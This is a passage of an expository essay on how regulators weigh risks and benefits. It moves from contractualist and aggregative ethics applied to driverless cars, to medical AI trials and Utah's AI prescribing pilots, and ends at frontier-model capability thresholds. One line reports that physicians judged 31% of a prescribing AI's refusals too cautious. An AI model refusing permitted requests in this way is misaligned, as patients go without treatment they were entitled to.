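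Taurek allowed for another reason to save the greater number. Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) refer to his case of an island whose residents jointly bought a rescue boat and have a policy for its use. A policy of saving as many people as possible could bind the boat's captain because the islanders share the boat and the policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved. A road authority might defend an aggregate test in the same way if all road users could expect to gain from it, but in the first version of Goodall's example, people who only walk could not expect to gain.

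T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) set out contractualism, the theory that an act is right if people could justify it to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The theory considers each person's objection separately and doesn't add objections together. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon would interrupt it however many people were watching, because no single viewer's loss is nearly as bad as Jones's.

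When the harms on each side are equally serious, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie. If one life balances another, each additional person on the larger side should make some difference, or the decision would treat that person as if they did not exist. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm, 2005) examines this argument, Kamm's own version of it, and Michael Otsuka's criticism of both. Otsuka objects that the additional person tips the balance only in combination with others, which looks like aggregation after all.

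Under Scanlon's tie-break, a regulator that judged the policy by who lives and who dies would approve Goodall's fleet, because deaths on one side balance deaths on the other and more people survive. But the regulator could not use shorter journeys to offset a death. Lütge made a similar point in the Just Auto interview, saying that a car should not fatally injure one person to avoid grazing several. Under the tie-break, the regulator would also have to reject an expected net benefit test, because it adds time, money and deaths into one sum.

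Alastair Norcross defended that kind of sum in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet most people think a higher limit is permissible, even though its main benefit is convenience. Norcross concludes that people who accept ordinary speed limits already accept deaths in exchange for small benefits to many others. If so, a certifier has no principled reason to exclude journey times from an aggregate test.

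Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) takes a middle position, known as limited aggregation. A person's claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. In simplified form, if S is the strongest competing claim and k a fraction between 0 and 1, a claim sᵢ is relevant only if

sᵢ ≥ k × S.

The decision-maker then adds up the relevant claims and ignores the rest. Voorhoeve bases relevance on when people may put themselves first. If someone could permissibly save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, the loss of a leg is relevant to a death. Nobody could permissibly let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant however many there are. In certification, a regulator would add deaths and serious injuries into a single total and leave out bruises and delays. This is similar to how Waymo counts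 its serious crashes, but the regulator would also need to decide how many lost legs equal a death.

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation can be consistent. In simplified form, the argument supposes that a million people each have a migraine, and that a treatment would cure them but has a one in a million chance of killing each patient. Treating each person seems right, because the cure is worth such a small risk. But treating all of them will lead, on average, to one death in return for a million cured migraines. Limited aggregation forbids that trade, even though it results from decisions that each seemed acceptable.

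A regulator that approves software updates one at a time could fall into this inconsistency. Suppose a company proposes 1,000 updates, each of which shortens journeys slightly and adds 0.001 expected deaths a year. Each looks harmless, but together they add one expected death a year for the sake of convenience. The regulator could avoid the inconsistency by keeping a running total for the fleet and judging each update against it. Horton, however, concludes that only full aggregation avoids the problem, and full aggregation would again weigh convenience against deaths.

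### Prospects beforehand and victims afterwards

Someone who rejects aggregation can still accept Norcross's speed limit, because each driver trades a small risk of death for shorter journeys throughout the year. This argument judges the policy ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. An ex post judgment considers what happens to people afterwards. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the ex post version, which compares the foreseeable outcomes across a population, including the deaths.

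Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma this creates. Ex post objections would rule out most public policy, but if only ex ante objections count, it is unclear how the theory differs from cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a driverless service saves each of 50 million people 20 hours a year but adds five deaths. Ex post, the service is wrong, because some people die with it and nobody else would lose more than 20 hours a year without it. The same reasoning would rule out almost every road. Ex ante, each person accepts an extra one-in-ten-million risk of death in return for 20 hours, which is a good trade.

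Where everyone has the same prospects, it does not differ at all. If a policy has total benefits B and total harms H, valued on one scale, and N people share both equally, each person's expected gain is

(B − H) / N,

which is positive whenever the total is. The two approaches separate only when some people bear more of the risk than others.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second, but every child has better prospects with it, so Frick considers it permissible. If doctors knew in advance which 1,000 children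 it would fail, those children would have a decisive objection. The German report draws much the same distinction between vaccination and the hijacked plane.

In the first version of Goodall's example, approval adds 1 in 100,000 to each pedestrian's yearly risk, while refusal denies each occupant a reduction of 2.5 in 100,000. The occupant has the stronger complaint, so a regulator who compared prospects in this way would approve the cars. Ex ante contractualism can therefore permit a policy that leaves some people worse off. In the third version, each visually impaired pedestrian faces an increase of 20 in 100,000 and has a complaint eight times as strong as an occupant's. The regulator would refuse the cars, although the total number of lives saved is still 900.

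Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, starts from the same point but draws a stricter rule, that regulators should permit a risky but beneficial activity only if they can expect it to make nobody worse off. Strict safety standards are one way to satisfy this rule. Under it, regulators would also reject the cars in the first version. The rule matches the condition in the German report better than Frick's comparison does, but it also allows a tiny increase in one person's risk to block a large reduction in risk for millions.

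Ex ante judgement also depends on how much the regulator knows. Before anyone tests how well the cars detect visually impaired people, the best estimate for every pedestrian is an increase in risk of 1 in 100,000, and the cars pass. After the test, the estimate for that group rises to 20 in 100,000, and the cars fail. This gives companies a reason not to run the test. A certifier who uses ex ante reasoning should require detection tests for people likely to be at special risk, as Families for Safe Streets has proposed, and should do so before accepting any average.

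A related objection is that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, as Goodall (2016) suggests in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Goodall notes that the American government values preventing one expected death at 9.4 million dollars, but that most people don't apply this figure when deciding whether to rescue actual victims, such as trapped miners. A regulator who accepted Goodall's suggestion would give extra weight to concentrated risks, so a one in two chance of death for two people would count for more than a one in a million chance for a million people, although each amounts to one expected death.

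Choosing which fault to repair raises the same issue. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a company can afford only one of two improvements. The first would cut 10 million people's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, saving 100 lives. The second would cut 500,000 people's risk by 10 in 100,000, saving 50. A test of total deaths favours the first, while ex ante contractualism favours the second because each person it helps gains more. John argues that the theory fits common intuitions in many such cases but may not fit all of them.

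Philosophers also dispute whether ex ante contractualism avoids aggregation. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that it implicitly relies on aggregation. Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) contends that minimising the strongest individual complaint has implausible results whether one applies the rule ex ante or ex post. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live with. Under this proposal, a certifier would compare prospects before approval and later examine who was hurt, which a regulator with good crash reports could do.

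### Fair exchange, compensation and consent

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson justifies risk differently. He starts from a right not to be endangered by other people, but notes that modern life would be impossible if that right were absolute. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For instance, drivers endanger each other, but each benefits from being allowed to drive. Under this criterion, Goodall's fleet would be acceptable if everyone both rides and walks, but not if 10 million people only walk and receive nothing in return.

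Money could be that return. The taxi example valued each death prevented at $6 million. At that value, compensating each pedestrian for an additional risk of 1 in 100,000 would take $60 a year, or $600 million for all 10 million. The occupants' safety gain is worth $6 billion, so they could pay the pedestrians in full through a tax on fares and keep 90% of the benefit. A standard cost-benefit analysis requires only that such a payment be possible, and the pedestrians are still worse off if it is never made. An actual payment might satisfy Hansson and Morgan-Knapp, at least for people who would freely accept $60 for the risk. Some would refuse, and children cannot accept on their own behalf.

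Paying victims after a crash supports injured people and bereaved families and gives the company a reason to prevent crashes, but it cannot restore a life. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend fair compensation for crash victims, possibly without requiring proof of fault. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot show that victims of a justified risk are owed reasonable compensation for the harm they eventually suffer. Under this theory, if each person's prospects were good enough to justify the policy, a victim has simply had bad luck. Most people would think that a child hit by an approved robotaxi deserves compensation, so a certifier should treat insurance as a separate condition.

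Consent can justify imposing risk mainly on passengers, since pedestrians cannot opt out. A parliament can approve a policy on everyone's behalf, but when 40 million voters gain and 10 million lose, a majority vote is weak evidence that the losers agree. Consent also matters for adoption, because the Ethics Commission holds that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify forcing people to use automated cars. A supporter of early deployment may therefore count the lives that faster adoption would save, but may not assume that the state will make people adopt the cars.

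The best compensation for extra danger is probably extra safety. Better crossings would provide it, and different driving software might too, because much of the risk depends on small choices the software constantly makes. Goodall's 2016 paper describes a patent for a car that moves away from a large truck on one side and closer to a small car on the other. This lowers the total risk, but over millions of miles it shifts crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars without anyone's consent.

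Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that includes distribution in the calculation. It generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each road user on each path, and rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. Among the paths that remain, it looks for a low value of

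w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × worst possible harm,

along with terms for comfort and speed, and a reduced weight for risk to people who cause the danger themselves. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 in a million and a cyclist 5 in a million, and another gives each of them 3.5. The first has the lower average, 3 against 3.5. If the other terms are equal, the software will still choose the second path as long as inequality has more than an eighth of the weight of average risk. A regulator could ask to see those weights and would find a moral judgement written down as a number.

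In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) compared a simulated car that minimised only its own risk with one that balanced everyone's. Across 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway, the second car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk to itself and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The simulation covered only a few kinds of traffic, and its risk scores are not death rates.

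If similar percentages applied to the first version of Goodall's example, a 17% reduction in pedestrian deaths would bring them back to 500 a year, and no category of road user would be worse off than with human drivers. Occupant deaths would rise by 220 to 260. The country would still have at least 730 fewer deaths a year than with human drivers, but 120 to 160 more than if the cars had minimised the total.

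## Medical AI: accuracy targets, patient outcomes and benefit-risk review

Software that looks for disease also trades one harm for another. Setting it to flag disease more readily raises its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, but lowers its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, so more healthy people are sent for further tests. In 2018 the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for eye disease, after a trial against accuracy targets fixed in advance. The Swedish MASAI trial instead randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI and counted the cancers that appeared afterwards. The eye trial is closer to a fixed threshold and the breast trial to an aggregate outcome test, although each has elements of both.

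### Accuracy targets for an eye test

Diabetic retinopathy, which damages the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph both retinas. The software then decides within seconds, without a doctor having to look at the pictures, whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

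Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the test that led to the authorisation. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American practices. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

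The study had analysable results from 819 people. The readers found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of those, for a sensitivity of 87.2% after a small statistical adjustment. It cleared 556 of the other 621, for a specificity of 90.7% after correction for the deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients. The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

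The trial could formally succeed without meeting those targets, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. With 198 ill patients, an observed sensitivity of roughly 81% would have been enough. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be under 85%.

The result also depends on which patients the analysis includes. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 people. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%, which misses the 85% target but still passes the formal test. The software rejected the photographs of another 33 people as too poor to judge, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would give a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%. A clinic that refers everyone with unusable photographs would not miss them, so whether they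 are missed depends on the clinic's procedures as much as on the software.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists using a standard examination detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The target was not based on what currently happens to patients. A program with 80% sensitivity would have fallen short of the target while detecting a larger share of cases than any of the three groups of specialists.

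Later studies gave mixed results. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch study of version 2.0 of the software in people with type 2 diabetes. Its sensitivity was 91% under one disease grading scheme and 68% under another, with a specificity of about 85% under both. The same program would pass or fail an 85% sensitivity threshold depending on the grading scheme. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with eye specialists' examinations. It did best on severe disease, with 94.4% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity, but these figures exclude patients who had no image or an unusable one. When the researchers included those patients, every measure of accuracy fell.

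### Cancers found and cancers missed in MASAI

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but a person made every final decision.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome in January. That outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of the last screening. These tend to be more aggressive or advanced than cancers found at screening. The table combines these results with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results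 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, screening in this group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With all the women included, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives rates of 6.4 and 5.0.

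Chance could easily explain the 12% fall in interval cancers that ecancer attributes to AI-supported screening, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 12%.

The MASAI trial used a less demanding test. Its researchers decided in advance to count AI support as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, or about 19 extra cases among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI support passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial therefore applied a fixed threshold to an aggregate outcome, and the researchers had to judge how many additional late diagnoses would be tolerable in return for less reading and more cancers found early.

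### What random assignment adds

Because women were randomly assigned to one kind of screening or the other, any difference between the groups beyond chance should reflect the whole arrangement, including how radiologists respond to the software. An accuracy test of the software alone leaves out the radiologists' response, which can matter a great deal. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers without AI support and 75% with it. With the software's advice, they caught 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously caught. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so the advice had made them more reluctant to flag a mammogram as suspicious. Ordinary screening contains far fewer cancers, and MASAI found that sensitivity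 rose with AI support, but nobody could have predicted either result from the software's accuracy score alone.

A control group also helps reveal overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. During screening and the following two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size, so they should have started with about the same number of tumours. The 65 additional diagnoses are probably a mixture of cancers found years early, overdiagnosed cancers and chance. Finding a cancer years early may save a woman's life, whereas overdiagnosis exposes her to unnecessary treatment.

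An accuracy test counts both as successes. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 77%, still above the control group's 73.8%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers overdiagnosis less likely than real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the next screening rounds would be better evidence, because if AI support finds dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up later among the same women.

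Outcome trials take longer than accuracy studies. The IDx-DR researchers recruited everyone within seven months, while MASAI took almost five years from the first woman's enrolment to the published outcome, and software changes faster than that. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the program, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. The newer version would probably do at least as well in a trial, but its different mix of scores changes which mammograms get a second reader, so the trial's result does not strictly apply to it. A regulator could rerun an accuracy test on stored images for each new version and reserve randomised trials for new uses or major changes.

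### How medical regulators weigh benefits against harms

American law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, which means weighing its probable health benefits against its probable risks. Under the FDA's 2019 guidance, reviewers consider how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, and how severe, likely and lasting the harms are. For a diagnostic test, the harms include what happens to patients after a false result. Reviewers also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives patients have, and how much risk patients would accept. The guidance has no formula for weighing these factors, and under it the agency can accept more uncertainty when patients lack a good alternative.

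Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection for health and safety. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike ALARP, this wording has no exception for measures that cost too much. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes a positive effect on public health, so the maker of a screening program could argue that the program provides a benefit by reaching people whom specialists do not.

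Manufacturers in the United States and Europe use ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. Innolitics (2022), for example, lists it among the standards for a later retinal program made by Aeye Health. The manufacturer sets an acceptable level of risk, identifies the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and reduces any risk that is too high. If a risk stays above the acceptable level and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may still go ahead by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it, so the limit is not strictly a fixed threshold. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the remaining risks together.

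The fixed requirements in medicine are mostly duties on manufacturers. Both the EU regulation and ISO 14971 require manufacturers to make the design itself safer before relying on alarms or protective features, and to use warnings last. Even if its product helps many people, a manufacturer must still analyse the risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor the product after launch.

The American rules for retinal software likewise require clinical data on sensitivity and specificity but set no minimum percentage for either. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* put IDx-DR in class II, the middle of three risk classes, through a procedure for devices with no existing equivalent. A new class II device needs "special controls" that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, as the FDA explained in a letter about a glucose monitor. The controls for retinal software,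 reproduced by Innolitics, begin with a comprehensive hazard analysis and also require training for users.

The 85% target therefore applied to one trial and never became a legal limit. Later manufacturers can gain clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IDx-DR can then serve as the comparator, as an existing train does under the French GAMAB rule.

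### A test that misses the target but finds more disease

A strict accuracy bar can exclude a test that would find more ill people, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people are due for a check and 100 of them are ill. Specialists have a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but only half of the people attend, so it finds about 48 of the ill. An AI test at the local practice has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it reaches 90% of people. It finds 72 of the ill but fails a bar of 85% sensitivity.

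| | Specialist test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 500 | 900 |
| Ill people found | 47.5 | 72 |
| Ill people wrongly cleared | 2.5 | 18 |
| Ill people never tested | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 22.5 | 81 |

The AI test finds 24.5 more ill people and causes 58.5 more false alarms, or about 2.4 for each additional person found. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a false alarm is. Decision-curve analysis, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, expresses this in one formula:

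net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of ill people whom the test finds (true positives), FP the number of false alarms (false positives), n the number of people, and p the threshold probability. This last figure is the lowest chance of illness at which a patient or doctor would want to act, for example by arranging a referral.

The weight on false alarms follows from that definition. If someone has exactly a chance p of being ill, acting and not acting are equally good. The expected benefit of acting on a real case, p × B, must then equal the expected harm of acting on a false one, (1 − p) × H. So

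H/B = p/(1 − p).

Someone who would want a referral once the chance of illness reaches 10% treats a false alarm as one-ninth as bad as a missed case. Someone whose threshold is 50% treats the two as equally bad.

With p at 10%, the specialist test has a net benefit of 0.045 and the AI test 0.063. The difference is equivalent to finding 18 more ill people per 1,000 with no additional false alarms. The AI test has the higher net benefit until p reaches about 30%. At 50%, its net benefit is negative, so it would do more harm than testing nobody.

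These results count everyone who was due for a check. If n included only the people who took each test, the specialist test would score higher at the 10% threshold, at 0.09 compared with 0.07 for the AI. An accuracy bar also favors the specialist test, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who were tested. A regulator will prefer the specialists if the aim is to serve each tested patient well, and the AI if the aim is to reduce the number of people who go blind.

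The right threshold depends on the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues note that an eye specialist examines everyone whom IDx-DR refers, so a false alarm should not lead to unnecessary treatment. A false alarm in breast screening may lead to anxiety and invasive, costly procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But a missed breast cancer can kill, so the greater harm from each false alarm does not by itself mean that false alarms should get more weight in the formula.

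The formula also treats an ill person who was wrongly cleared the same as one who was never tested. The wrongly cleared person may be worse off, because they might ignore symptoms or skip the next appointment. The AI test wrongly clears 18 people, while the specialists wrongly clear fewer than three. An advocate of the accuracy bar could fairly argue that a regulator is more responsible for those 18 than for people who didn't come in for testing.

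Restricting who can use the AI test would partly answer this objection. If the 500 people who already see specialists continued to do so, and only another 400 people took the AI test, the specialists and the test together would find 79.5 ill people with 58.5 false alarms. That is better on both counts than the AI test alone. Regulators already approve medical products for particular groups of patients, though they have less control over whether people stop seeing specialists once a cheaper test is available.

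Refusing the test might be right if the manufacturer could soon improve it. At 85% sensitivity it would find 76.5 people a year, 4.5 more than the current version. But if the regulator kept the test off the market for a year in the meantime, 24.5 people whom the current version would have found would go undetected. The improved version would need more than five years to make up for them. As in RAND's model of driverless cars, the loss comes mainly from people who go without during the delay. This argument against refusal fails if the manufacturer could have improved the test before applying and chose not to.

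### Averages and surrogate measures

Averaging across groups raises moral objections, and it can also hide a fault that engineers could repair. Suppose a trial includes 200 ill patients, and the software detects 144 of 160 (90%) in one group and 30 of 40 (75%) in another. Overall sensitivity is 87%, which passes an 85% bar. The smaller group's result would not prove that anything was wrong, because its confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86% and so includes the 85% bar.

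Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy, but with only 198 ill participants, they could have missed a real gap. They could not analyse results for 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) and 34 of 557 white participants (6%). They report no significant difference in exclusions by race, but a direct comparison of these two groups shows a gap that chance would produce in only about one in a thousand trials. Most of the 73 exclusions were due to missing gradings from the Wisconsin centre, so the software may not be the cause.

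Cataracts and other clouding of the lens had a clearer effect. They affected or prevented the grading of 48% of the people left out, compared with 10% of those analysed. A practice with mostly elderly patients might therefore get fewer usable results than the trial suggests.

A regulator could require each group to meet the accuracy target separately, but this would take a larger trial. The IDx-DR researchers calculated that they needed at least 149 participants with the disease. Applying the same standard to four groups would take about 600, or about 2,500 participants in total if 24% had the disease, as in their sample. Even a larger outcome trial may not show whether a benefit holds for every group. MASAI's gain in sensitivity held across age and breast density, but not for cancers still confined to the ducts or glands where they began. Its researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity,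 so the trial cannot show whether the gain differed by either.

Accuracy is also a surrogate measure, which researchers use because it should predict an outcome patients care about, such as whether they can still see in ten years. For a correct positive result to lead to that outcome, the patient has to see a specialist, the specialist has to recommend treatment, and the treatment has to work. In the invented example, the specialist can act on a positive result at once, but the AI test can only refer the patient to a specialist. The AI test finds 72 true cases, 50% more than the specialists' 48, but if fewer than two-thirds of those 72 patients kept their appointments, it would lead to less treatment.

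According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, most evidence on AI for retinal images comes from accuracy studies rather than trials of patient outcomes. In breast screening, interval cancers are closer to what patients experience, but they are still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. The reduced reading workload helps patients only if radiologists use the time for something useful, such as shortening the wait for other scans.

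A regulator can still reasonably base a decision on surrogates when the later steps are well understood. Doctors know that early treatment of retinopathy prevents blindness, so a regulator need not wait ten years to confirm it again. The least certain step is whether patients attend, which a health service can measure within months.

### Staged approval in Utah

When a regulator has neither kind of evidence, it can let a system start with few patients and close supervision, then relax the supervision as results come in. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatment, in a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and Nolla Health's Nolla Derm app can then issue a first prescription for a cream or other topical treatment. The app can choose only from treatments the company approved beforehand,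 according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, over at least eight weeks, the software prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
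3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every side effect and every case that the software passes to a person.

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different account, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second, and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state.

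These conditions are fixed thresholds, so one serious reaction would halt progress even if the software had spared thousands of patients a long wait for a dermatologist. Meeting them would also support only modest conclusions. If the first 100 patients receive one prescription each, software with a true agreement rate of 93% would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. By the rule of three, seeing no serious adverse events in 500 patients is compatible with a risk of up to 0.6%. This evidence may be enough for acne creams, which are well understood, but it would be a poor basis for letting software prescribe heart drugs.

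Physicians' agreement with the software is also a surrogate measure. In the first stage, they see the software's recommendation before they decide, and the mammogram experiment showed how much such advice can sway experts. A stricter test would compare the software's recommendation with the treatment physicians chose before seeing it.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that whether an AI meets an accuracy threshold can depend on how accuracy is defined. Since early 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew about 190 common medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended. When a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two supported the software in 97%. Doctronic would meet a 95% threshold only on the second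 figure. Physicians also thought that 31% of the software's refusals were too cautious. The company can tune the software to approve more requests, which would presumably help some patients and put others at greater risk.

Doctronic's stages are larger than Nolla's. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still checking every request. A company can therefore stay at the first stage for a long time, which suggests that the stages impose some restraint.

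In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the project only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 members signed the letter. The state continued the pilot and set up a working group with the board. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

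Some requirements do not loosen at any stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by the software's output, states that Utah does not endorse the product, and leaves federal law in force. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in *ASCO AI in Oncology* whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, a requirement Utah cannot waive.

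The main weakness of both pilots is that they measure benefit late or not at all. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Measuring safety before benefit is sensible for the first few hundred patients, but it becomes harder to defend as the numbers grow, since even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it. Without evidence of benefit, the state cannot use a benefit-risk assessment to decide whether to make the arrangement permanent.

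Utah could measure the app's benefits cheaply in the second stage of the acne pilot. It could randomly assign willing applicants either to start with the app at once or to seek treatment the usual way for three months. Researchers would compare how soon each group got treatment, how much their skin improved, and how many had side effects. A few hundred people would be too few to reveal rare harms, but probably enough to show whether the app helps. Acne is mild enough that the people asked to wait for the app would lose little.

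## Frontier AI models: capability limits, risk limits and overall judgement

Utah could let an acne app start with 100 patients because the worst likely result of a mistake is a bad reaction to a cream. Starting small is less informative for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), because the first 100 users are unlikely to include the one in a million who wants help with a biological weapon. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities before release, but they disagree about what should happen when they find them. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, replaced a commitment to stop at fixed limits with a broader judgement of risks and benefits. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a new fixed limit for the whole industry.

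### What a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, beyond which its developer needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide someone with a science degree through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe one that would forbid a model to add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is also a risk threshold.

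Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. The same model is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it, or if society is less prepared. But a company can test what its model does far more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They therefore recommend that the company first set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to find which capabilities would push the risk above it. The risk model maps the steps from a capability to a harm. The company would base most of its decisions on the capabilities identified this way.

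An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that a model's help leads to a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths. Analysts expect two groups a year to try to use the model for this, and expect its safeguards to miss 5% of them. If the model's help raises a group's chance of success by u, the added risk is

2 × 0.05 × u = 0.1u,

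so u must not exceed 0.1 percentage points. Safeguards that missed only 0.5% of attempts would raise the limit to 1 percentage point. This is why companies usually pair a capability threshold with a set of safeguards.

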